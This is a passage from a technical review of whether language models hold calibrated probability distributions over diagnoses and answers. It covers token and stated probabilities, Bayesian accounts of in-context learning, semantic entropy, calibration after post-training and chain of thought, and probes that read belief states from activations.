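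The stated probabilities were unstable. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the text, Llama 3's calibration error for heart failure dropped from 0.77 to 0.01. Since 11% of the patients had heart failure, the model must have usually stated a high probability before the addition and averaged close to 11% after it, which is a larger change than knowing a patient's sex can justify.

These results support the claim in the paper's title that next-word probability is not pre-test probability. For these two models and this kind of prompt, neither the token score nor the stated number was a useful estimate of risk. But there are several reasons not to conclude that language models in general lack probabilities for diagnoses.

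Both models are old, and neither wrote out any reasoning before answering. The input was a string of about two dozen measurements, with no symptoms or history, unlike most of the text that models learn from. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that models do better on clinical jargon that appears more often in pretraining text, and that jargon common in clinical notes is often rare in that text. So the models may have failed because they could not make sense of the input, in which case the result is weak evidence about how they would handle a case described in ordinary prose.

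The success of the embeddings is equally hard to interpret. It shows that the activations contained information that helps to predict sepsis. But the classifier, like any probe, may have learned its own rule from blood pressure and laboratory values that were in the prompt and remained recoverable from the activations. Gao and colleagues call the result unsurprising because both this method and the baseline rely on training a classifier. Training the same classifier on embeddings from a network with random parameters would help test whether the language model contributed more. If that worked as well, the language model would have done no more than pass on the numbers. The experiment did not include this comparison, so it can't show whether the model had already weighed the diagnoses.

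### The reply from hidden causes

The main reply to the argument is that a perfect predictor of text would have to behave as if it weighed diagnoses, even though nobody asked it to. Suppose a case report depends on a hidden cause $d$, the disease the patient had. Let $x$ be the text so far. If the possible diseases cover every case and don't overlap, the probability of the next token splits into one part for each disease:

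$$p(\text{next}\mid x)=\sum_d p(\text{next}, d\mid x)=\sum_d p(d\mid x)\,p(\text{next}\mid d,x)$$

The second step only uses the definition of conditional probability. The term $p(d\mid x)$ is the probability of the disease given the text so far, and Bayes' theorem determines it:

$$p(d\mid x)=\frac{p(d)\,p(x\mid d)}{\sum_{d'}p(d')\,p(x\mid d')}$$

Suppose every report about a breathless patient concerns either pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism, and 75% concern pneumonia. The words "came on suddenly" appear in 20% of the pneumonia reports and 60% of the embolism reports. The drug the doctor gave appears later in each report. It is heparin, a blood thinner, in 80% of the embolism reports and 10% of the pneumonia reports. Among patients with the same disease, the choice of drug doesn't depend on how the breathlessness began.

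Before the report describes the onset, the ideal probability of "heparin" is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 27.5%. After the words "came on suddenly", the weights are 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for embolism and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for pneumonia, so the two diseases are equally likely. The ideal probability of "heparin" rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%. A model that ignored what the onset implies about the disease would stay at 27.5% and have a higher loss. An observer who knows the 80% and 10% figures can recover the equal weights from the 45%, so the ideal predictor has a distribution over diagnoses at least in the weak sense.

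*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) developed this idea to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", without being told that the task was to give nationalities. In the paper's account, each training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. The model has to infer this concept to predict the document, and it also infers a concept from the examples in a prompt.

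Xie and colleagues showed mathematically why examples help. If we ignore some correction terms, each example multiplies the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one by the example's probability under the wrong concept divided by its probability under the right one. If that ratio is one half each time, ten examples reduce the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of 1,024. They proved that with enough examples the prediction becomes the best possible, provided the right concept is different enough from the others. This holds even though a list of unrelated examples is an unusual kind of text.

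In a test on a small artificial dataset with known hidden concepts, both transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older type, learned from examples in the prompt. This ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, covers later related work, including evidence that transformers mimic a Bayesian predictor on kinds of problems absent from their training data. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy problems to large models.

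### How far the reply goes

The equation specifies what an ideal predictor outputs but not how it computes that output. In the example, a table with the entry "came on suddenly: heparin 45%" would predict just as well without representing either disease.

The main problem with a table is its size. Thirty findings that can each be present or absent form over a billion combinations, and almost every new patient's combination would be missing from the table. If the findings are independent within each disease, Bayes' theorem needs only 61 numbers to weigh two diseases: how common one of them is, and how often each finding occurs in each disease. A model with limited space that has to handle new cases would therefore benefit from learning something like the weights. This is the most persuasive part of the reply, and it has some support from experiments in which small transformers learn to predict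 text generated by a known hidden process. But a model could also handle new cases by combining memories of similar reports, or by learning rules of thumb that work for common presentations and fail for rare ones.

Inferring the weight on each disease from the model's output also requires knowing, or assuming, how the text depends on each disease. The 45% for "heparin" implies equal weights if the drug appears in 80% of embolism reports and 10% of pneumonia reports. If the figures were 75% and 30%, the same 45% would imply a weight of one third for embolism. Looking at many continuations would narrow the possibilities, but real reports involve far more than two diseases.

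Xie and colleagues also assume that the model fits its training distribution exactly, which no real model does. They found that larger models learned better from the examples in a prompt than smaller models with the same pretraining loss, so two models can predict the training text equally well and still treat an unusual prompt differently. A doctor's question about a new patient may well be an unusual prompt. The derivation is even weaker for post-trained models, which developers optimize for reward.

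Even a perfect fit would give the wrong weights for some purposes, because $p(d)$ is the share of *reports* about a disease. In the example, embolism accounts for 25% of written cases. If only 10% of a hospital's breathless patients have an embolism, and the onset is sudden in the same proportions as before, a sudden onset should raise a patient's probability of embolism to 25%. The calculation is (0.10 × 0.6) / (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.2) = 0.25. The ideal predictor of the reports gives 50%, which is correct for the reports but twice the correct probability for the patient.

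The difference may be smaller in practice, because the text can indicate where a case comes from. If a prompt clearly describes consecutive patients in an emergency department, an ideal predictor would use the frequencies in texts about such patients, but this only helps if the training data contained enough of those texts. Authors also choose what to mention, and a doctor who already knows that the patient had an embolism is more likely to write down a long flight. The findings in a published case may therefore point to the diagnosis more strongly than those in an ordinary patient's notes.

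The reply therefore makes it plausible that a good base model weighs possible causes in some form, but it doesn't show that the weights are calibrated for patients or consistent between prompts. "Does this patient have an embolism?" and "Is this patient free of embolism?" begin different texts, so the equation applies to each separately.

### Goldstein's argument from incoherence

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024), Simon Goldstein builds on this last point to make a much stronger claim, that next-word prediction guarantees incoherence. When someone asks a model for a probability, it outputs a number that is likely to come next in the text, and the most likely numbers after different questions need not be consistent with each other.

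Incoherent probabilities expose a model to a Dutch book, which *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes as a combination of bets that is certain to lose money for whoever holds the probabilities. Suppose a model gives 40% to an embolism and 70% to no embolism, and treats these as fair prices for bets. It will pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the patient has an embolism, and $70 for a ticket worth $100 if not. Together the tickets cost $110, and they return $100 whether or not the patient has an embolism.

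Goldstein makes a parallel argument about choices. A model that picks the most likely description of an action is not maximising expected value. Suppose most texts comparing antibiotics with a scan favour the scan, most comparing a scan with blood thinners favour blood thinners, and most comparing blood thinners with antibiotics favour antibiotics. A model that follows the majority each time has circular preferences, so someone could charge it a small fee for every swap, indefinitely. Goldstein takes these weaknesses as a reason to doubt how far language models can become agents, but also as a possible means of controlling them.

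The best reply is that the argument depends on the model's outputs following the probabilities of text, and developers can train a model to do something else. Suppose they ask a model about thousands of patients and reward each answer with a proper scoring rule once they know the outcome. If 20% of patients with a certain chart have an embolism, the answer with the highest expected reward is 20% for "How likely is an embolism?" and 80% for "How likely is it that there is no embolism?" The reward doesn't compare the two answers, but they add up to 100% because the same patients determine both. Hofweber and colleagues similarly argue that people should have coherent beliefs because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

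There is some evidence that this happens. Andrews cites a 2025 finding by Chandak and colleagues that training a model on the outcomes of forecasts made its answers to related questions more consistent, although the training did not target consistency. Andrews also cites tests in which models that reason at length still gave substantially inconsistent forecasts. But a model can fall short of perfect coherence, as people do, and still have useful probabilities. Its inconsistent answers could also be distorted reports of a more consistent distribution inside it.

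For diagnoses, this kind of training would need confirmed outcomes. Physicians could supply them by reviewing charts, as they did for the 660 patients in Gao and colleagues' study. Training on doctors' unchecked diagnoses would only teach the model to predict what doctors write.

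## The distribution over answers that repeated sampling reveals

Researchers can test how well a trained model's answers work as probabilities by asking it the same question many times, counting the answers, and checking how often the most common one is right. This gives more evidence than arguments about the training loss, which can't settle the matter.

### From sampled texts to diagnoses

A model's next-token distributions fix the probability of every complete response. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, picture this as a tree in which each branch adds one token. Many paths lead to the same diagnosis, so the probability of a diagnosis is a sum over paths:

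$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ is a complete response and $c$ is the set of all responses with the same meaning. Each sampled response is a random walk down the tree, so the share of samples that end in a given diagnosis estimates that diagnosis's probability.

Suppose the doctor asks the model for the breathless patient's most likely diagnosis 200 times, each time in a new conversation. The model answers "pulmonary embolism" 30 times, "PE" 12 times and "a blood clot in the lungs" 6 times. It answers pneumonia 92 times, heart failure 45 times and pulmonary edema 15 times. Merging the three wordings for embolism gives 48 of 200 responses, the 24% from the earlier example. The standard error of this estimate is about three percentage points, and it would be about six with only 50 responses.

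Pulmonary edema is harder to classify. Heart failure has 30% if the doctor counts edema as heart failure, and 22.5% if not. Edema can also have other causes, so neither choice is clearly right. An answer distribution therefore depends on how the answers are grouped, as well as on the model, the prompt and the temperature.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a rule that a program can apply, which is that two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question. "PE" and "pulmonary embolism" pass this test when the question is about a diagnosis, although "PE" in a chart can also stand for "physical examination". "Edema from heart failure" implies "heart failure" but not the reverse, so the rule treats them as different answers. Kuhn and colleagues used a small classifier to judge implication. They checked it by hand on 300 answers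 and found that it was right more than 92% of the time. Some mistakes are medically important. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by OATML, the same Oxford group, reports that the system once merged "brain" with "central nervous system" when the question was what encephalitis inflames.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues wanted a single number for how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They defined semantic entropy as the entropy of the answer distribution:

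$$SE(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\log p(c\mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is zero if every response has the same meaning, and it grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. With 46% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure and 24% for embolism, the entropy is 1.06, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three diagnoses. With 90%, 5% and 5%, it would be 0.39.

Sampled answers have to be grouped by meaning before calculating their entropy. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats, the same as if the model had answered "Rome" instead of "It's Paris". Grouping the two Paris answers lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

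Semantic entropy was meant to flag questions that a model is likely to get wrong, without training anything on correct answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) narrowed this goal to detecting what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might name one mutant form of a protein on one run and a different form on the next. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, with models that are now old, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

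Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model makes every time. If all 200 responses said "pneumonia" and the patient had an embolism, it would be zero. It also doesn't give the doctor a probability. A value of 1.06 means that the answers vary a lot, and an AUROC of 0.79 shows that this variation helps rank questions by difficulty. Measuring calibration requires comparing the share of the most common answer with how often that answer is right.

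That share comes out too high if the same samples are used both to select the answer and to measure its share, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. If a model gives each of two diagnoses half the time, whichever appears more often in ten samples has an average share of 62%, not 50%. With 50 samples, the average is 56%. The remedy is to select the answer on one batch of samples and measure its share on another. Wang and colleagues did this with commercial models from five companies, and the resulting confidence was usually better calibrated than the confidence the models stated in words.

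### Early results on calibration

Researchers first tested calibration on multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single token, so there are no paraphrases to group. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's largest base models of the time were well calibrated over the lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Kadavath and colleagues did not expect models to be calibrated without listed options, because a model would have to divide its probability among paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

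A post-trained version of the same models looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three sets of questions. This would make sense if post-training had mostly sharpened the distribution. With two options, multiplying their scores by 2.5 turns 70% into 89%, and a temperature of 2.5 reverses this by dividing the scores by 2.5. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the same loss of calibration in GPT-4, a much larger model, which was highly calibrated on a set of exam questions before post-training and clearly less so afterwards.

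### Why a lower loss can bring calibration

A team at Apple extended this to free-form answers and offered an explanation. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, start with a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question and a response and returns a class. For the breathless patient, $B$ would map both "PE" and "pulmonary embolism" to the class "embolism". The function turns a language model into a classifier whose output is the answer distribution $\pi_x$. Its prediction is the most probable class $k^*$, and its confidence is that class's probability. If $y$ is the correct answer, the model is $B$-confidence-calibrated when, for every level of confidence $c$,

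$$P\bigl(B(x,y)=k^*\mid \pi_x(k^*)=c\bigr)=c$$

Of the questions on which the top answer has 70%, the top answer must be right for 70%.

Now suppose the top answer is right for only 60% of the questions where its class has 70% of the probability. Multiplying the probability of every text in that class by 0.64, then rescaling so that everything sums to 1, lowers the class to 60%. This reduces the average cross-entropy loss on these questions by about 0.023, because the correct answer loses a seventh of its probability in 60% of cases and gains a third in the other 40%. If the top answer had been right 70% of the time, every adjustment of this kind would have raised the loss.

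Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly $B$-confidence-calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with one multiplier for each level of confidence, lowers its loss. The theorem covers any collapsing function, including one that sorts answers by length. They also prove an approximate version, in which such adjustments can barely lower the loss of a nearly calibrated model.

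The theorem does not show that any real model has reached this state. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that base models come close, because training would already have made any improvement that is easy to learn. Earlier work proved a weaker version of this for somewhat idealized training. They also conjecture that the adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict which class its own answer will fall into. They prove only that a small circuit could compute the adjusted next-token probabilities from those predictions, and training might never find such a circuit.

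### Predicting the answer before writing it

A language model can change the probability of a diagnosis only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. Suppose that a model's answer starts with "pulmonary" 50% of the time, "PE" (pulmonary embolism) 25% and "pneumonia" 25%. After "pulmonary", it continues with "embolism" 90% of the time and "edema" 10%. The total probability of pulmonary embolism is then 70%. To bring this down to 60%, the model could lower "PE" to about 21% and "pulmonary" to about 45%, raise "pneumonia" to about 33%, and lower "embolism" after "pulmonary" to about 85%.

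The right changes depend on the total of 70%, which determines whether any change is needed, and on where each opening leads. The opening "pulmonary" needs a smaller cut than "PE" because some of its continuations are not embolisms. So before the first token, the model must already contain information about where its answer is likely to end up, though that information doesn't need to include the correct diagnosis.

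This is plausible for a short answer, but much less so for a response that opens with "Let us go through the findings" and reaches a diagnosis a thousand tokens later. To adjust the probability of ending at "embolism", the model would have to predict the result of reasoning it has not yet produced, and if it could do that reliably, it would have little need for the reasoning.

### Tests on four sets of questions

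Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on open models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used trivia, difficult factual questions, grade-school arithmetic and competition mathematics. Every prompt contained five solved examples. For each question they drew 50 responses at a temperature of 1, and another language model grouped the answers where simple text processing wasn't enough. They combined base and instruction-tuned models with three styles of answer, which made six configurations and more than 650 experiments:

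| | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Chain of thought (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Calibrated | Calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on arithmetic, overconfident on competition problems |

Nearly all base models that answered briefly were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters, which get many of the questions wrong. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, unlike in the earlier multiple-choice results. Whether the model answered in a word or a sentence made little difference, as expected if the calibration concerns meanings. The method selects and scores the top answer on the same 50 samples. This tends to inflate confidence, so the bias that Wang and colleagues describe is unlikely to explain the good results.

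Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They added a small set of trainable parameters (a LoRA adapter) to base models from the Qwen2.5 family and trained it to produce the model's own distribution of final answers to arithmetic questions, without the reasoning or phrasing in between. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter succeeded and poorly calibrated where it did poorly, which was mostly with chain of thought. This correlation covers 15 cases from one family of models, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't establish it. The test is still useful because it predicts calibration without using the correct answers.

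### Why post-training disturbs calibration

The proof depends on cross-entropy loss, but much of post-training uses other objectives. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain chart have pneumonia and 30% have an embolism, and training gives a reward of 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise. A model that answers in proportion to these frequencies gets an average reward of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a model that always answers "pneumonia" gets 0.70. The average reward is therefore highest when the model puts 100% probability on a diagnosis that is right 70% of the time. The same distribution would incur infinite cross-entropy loss whenever the patient had an embolism.

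The usual penalty for moving away from the original model reduces this narrowing of answers but doesn't prevent it. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's expected reward. If pneumonia starts at 70%, the other answer starts at 30%, and $\beta$ is 0.1, pneumonia ends up above 99%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximizing expected reward itself, because it persists even when developers tune such safeguards carefully.

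In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems with checkable answers. The model's average confidence on a separate set of competition problems, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence increased. Any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so the paper goes too far when it argues that the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. But a model earns no extra reward for keeping a variety of answers when it can't tell which is correct.

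Training can also weaken discrimination, the model's ability to give correct responses higher probabilities than incorrect ones, and a higher temperature would not necessarily fix this. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning brought the average probabilities of correct and incorrect responses closer together in a Llama model.

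Unlike preference training, instruction tuning on example answers keeps the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral-7B model with a version tuned on examples and a version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred one of two answers. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found the worst calibration with DPO among the methods it compared. One explanation is that a model trained on preferences neglects alternatives that might also be correct, which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) calls preference collapse.

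Developers' incentives also contribute to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Kalai and colleagues' point that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Overconfidence isn't inevitable, though, because a reward can also take calibration into account. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses a reward of this kind that reshapes the answer distribution itself.

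### Why chain of thought disturbs it

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer $a$ is an average over all the chains of thought $r$ it might have written:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid r,x)$$

Once a chain of thought has concluded that the patient has a clot, the next-token distribution may give "embolism" 99%, mostly because of the sentence before it. If only 48 of 200 sampled chains reach this conclusion, embolism has a probability of about 24% in the answer distribution, which a single run can't show. *CALIBER* (2026) makes a related distinction for reasoning models. Confidence before reasoning concerns whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterwards concerns whether the answer it gave is correct.

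Chain of thought may have made base models underconfident because their mistakes led to many different wrong answers. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains reach the correct result on each of many arithmetic problems, while the other 40% scatter over many wrong results. The most common answer is then almost always correct, but its share is only 60%. That share understates the accuracy of the majority vote, but it is about right for someone who runs the model once, who will get the correct answer about 60% of the time.

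Models that people consult about their health have usually gone through post-training, and many also reason at length. The best results come from base models that answer briefly, but few patients or doctors use these models.

### From questions in text to patients

These findings weaken the sceptical argument from next-token prediction. The token losses in an answer add up to the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability, so miscalibrated answers raise a model's loss, even though no term in the loss represents meaning.

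But the theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect a different result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. None of their four datasets consists of patients' cases, and even a model perfectly calibrated on published case reports could be miscalibrated in a hospital, where the mix of diseases is different.

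The guarantee also covers only the top answer, so for the breathless patient it applies to the 46% for pneumonia but not the 24% for embolism. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model's full distribution would be calibrated only if the model had learned a far larger family of adjustments, which they don't expect in general.

Confidence can be calibrated on average but too high for one answer and too low for another, as in the earlier example of 100 patients. This could happen even on questions that resemble the training text, unless the model has also learned to correct its confidence separately for each disease.

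The adapter experiment gives some evidence for the stronger claim that a model represents its possible answers internally. A small adapter could often predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone, which suggests that the model already had much of the necessary information before it generated the first token. But training the adapter changed how the network processed the question, so the training may have created some of that information. Finding out what the unmodified model represents requires examining its activations.

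## Whether a distribution can be read from a model's activations

For each token of text, a transformer passes a list of numbers, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to those numbers. In a model with nine billion parameters, the list may have 4,096 entries. The model turns the list from the last layer into next-token probabilities. A probe computes something else from the list at some layer, such as the probability of an embolism.

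### What a probe can show

Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known answers, then test the probe on other examples. If it does well, the activations contain the information. But a powerful probe may have computed the answer itself, as Gao and colleagues' embedding classifier may have done. A linear probe can compute much less, so its success suggests that the information is already in a simple form.

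To test whether the model also uses the information, researchers must change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can remove a direction from the activations (ablation), shift the activations along it (steering), or replace them with values that represent something else (patching). They use random changes of the same size as a control.

### A distribution in a triangle

The clearest case of an explicit distribution comes from a very small transformer. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained it on strings of the letters A, B and C generated by a process with three hidden states. At each step the process emits a letter and may move to another state, with probabilities that depend on its current state. The transformer saw only the letters and learned to predict the next one.

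An ideal observer who knows the rules of the process, but can't see its state, gives each state a probability and revises the three probabilities after every letter. Let the row vector $\eta$ hold these probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits the letter $x$ and moves to state $j$. The revised probabilities are

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

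where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator just makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is Bayes' theorem for a hidden cause that can change along the way. Suppose each state emits its own favourite letter 70% of the time and each of the others 15%, and the process then stays where it is 80% of the time and moves to each other state 10% of the time. An observer who starts with one third on each state gives the first state 59% after an A. A second A raises this to 71%. A B instead lowers it to 34% and puts 48% on the second state.

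Three probabilities that sum to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty in one possibility. The doctor's 50%, 20% and 30% for the breathless patient would be one such point, and the positive test would move it towards the embolism corner. For the process that Shai and colleagues used, the points that the observer's beliefs can reach form a fractal, because each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it, and a string of letters produces copies nested within copies.

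Shai and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer to the observer's three probabilities. When they plotted the map's output, the fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the map on only a fifth of the data and plotted the rest. When they paired the activations with the wrong probabilities, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the pattern did not come from the fitting method.

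The picture proves less than it seems to. In this process, the probabilities of the three states and the probabilities of the three possible next letters are linear functions of each other. A transformer trained to output the letter probabilities must compute them anyway, so a linear probe can't show which of the two sets its activations represent.

A second process avoids this problem. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Here the observer can have different beliefs about the hidden state that give the same probabilities for the next bit. The map worked for this process only when it had the activations of all the layers together. The distances between the transformer's encoded beliefs closely matched the distances between the observer's beliefs, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95. The R² was only 0.31 for the distances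 between next-bit probabilities. So the transformer encoded differences that didn't affect the next bit's probabilities but would matter later. Similarly, the words "The patient was" in a case report may have the same likely continuations whether the disease is pneumonia or an embolism, and the difference matters only when the report names the drug.

The model did not have to represent the distribution linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the same bits perfectly without doing so.

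These processes were far simpler than language. They had between three and five hidden states, and the researchers could calculate the right distribution for every string, which nobody can do for ordinary text. Language would also have far more hidden states than the residual stream has entries, so a model could hold such a distribution only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformer used the representation they had found.

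### Towards real language models

Later work has closed some of this gap. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) created a new five-state process for every sequence and described it at the start, so the model couldn't rely on memorization. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters matched the entropy of the exact Bayesian answer to within 0.0001 bits on sequences of the training length, and to within 0.03 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. A network of the same size without attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, was off by 0.4 bits. In another task, removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold, so the Bayesian calculation depended on all the layers, but this doesn't identify which activations hold the distribution.

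In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking text while pushing its activations in one of eight directions, switching about every 20 tokens. A new transformer, trained only on this text, partly learned to track the hidden direction. A linear probe on the new transformer's activations recovered the ideal observer's distribution over the eight directions with an R² of 0.49. The probe's top choice was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for a random guess.

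The best evidence from real language models comes from a very recent paper, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinarily trained open models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by a hidden process. Once the models' predictions had settled, which took 5,000 to 10,000 letters, linear probes recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with a best R² of between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. For two of the four families of processes, the activations carried more information about the beliefs than next-letter probabilities could explain.

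At the last ten positions in the prompt, Balcells and colleagues also changed the part of the activations that encoded the belief so that it encoded a different one. The model's predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied. A random belief did not move them to the same place, so it mattered which belief the researchers put in. This comes close to a distribution in the strong sense, a variable that holds a weight for each possibility and that the model uses to compute its output. But any belief about the hidden state includes the next-letter probabilities, and this component alone might have caused the change. In a separate test, the researchers altered only the rest of the belief and could read the alteration in later layers, but they don't know whether it affects what the model predicts further on.

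The results above all concern strings of two or three letters. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that a language model's activations also encode distributions over numerical quantities, along curved surfaces instead of straight directions. It leaves open whether this extends to ordinary language.

*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports that the last-layer activations of several language models vary mainly along one axis, which tracks how spread out the next-token distribution is. As the researchers added labelled examples to a prompt, the activations moved along this axis roughly as a Bayesian calculation of the uncertainty would predict. Yet removing the axis from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small model, did no specific damage to its Bayesian-like behaviour. The axis is easy to read, but the model can evidently do without it, perhaps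 because it stores the same information elsewhere.

### Reading confidence in a forecast

Outside such controlled settings, researchers usually train probes to predict whether the model's answer is right. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, did this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. It reads a question and some news articles, reasons, and then writes an answer and its confidence in it. Their probe reads layer 21 of 36 late in the reasoning and takes into account how the activations vary together across the tokens. They also trained simpler probes on two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The probes' confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the stated confidence in each case:

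| Model and questions | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, main test | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, sports news | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera news | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, main test | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, main test | 0.102 | 0.255 |

When Eternis-Forecaster stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

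That conclusion is stronger than the figures for this model support. On the main test, the probe and the stated confidence had almost the same AUROC, about 0.76, so the probe was better calibrated but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had also trained the probe on whether forecasts came true, but left the stated confidence uncorrected. Adjusting the stated confidence, for example by replacing 93% with 70%, might calibrate it just as well. In a test on mathematics problems, with a model trained to be calibrated, a corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The evidence for hidden knowledge is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, whose probe was also better than its stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.69.

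Sarfati and colleagues next removed single news articles from the prompt, or added a misleading one, and compared the change in the stated probability with the change in the probe's estimate. The two moved in the same direction in 83.6% of 1,792 cases. In 107 of the 1,792 cases, removing an article shifted the stated probability by more than five points while the written reasoning showed no detectable change. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107. The probe is therefore more informative than the written reasoning for checking which evidence influenced a forecast. This doesn't show that the model uses the value the probe reads, because the researchers changed the prompt and didn't intervene on the activations directly, so an article could affect both numbers separately.

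Much of the forecast also seems settled before the reasoning starts, unlike an answer that depends on a long calculation. Sarfati and colleagues gave a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer at once. The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after free reasoning on 67% of the questions in the main test, and on 64% and 56% in two sets of Al Jazeera questions. Reasoning raised accuracy in the main test by only 1.9 percentage points and barely changed the stated confidence.

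### A secret choice that drifts

A study of the game of 20 questions seems to suggest the opposite. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave a model ten numbers and told it to pick one secretly and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they asked in a copy of the conversation which number the model had picked, and read the probabilities of the ten possible replies. Despite its title, the study measured token probabilities and did not probe the model's activations.

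GPT-4o's most probable number changed on 43% of turns, and at least once in every game. When the candidates were named things instead of numbers, it changed on 23% of turns. The researchers had set the temperature to zero, so random sampling does not explain the changes. Even so, GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers never contradicted one another. The other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1, also changed their pick in nearly every game. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier.

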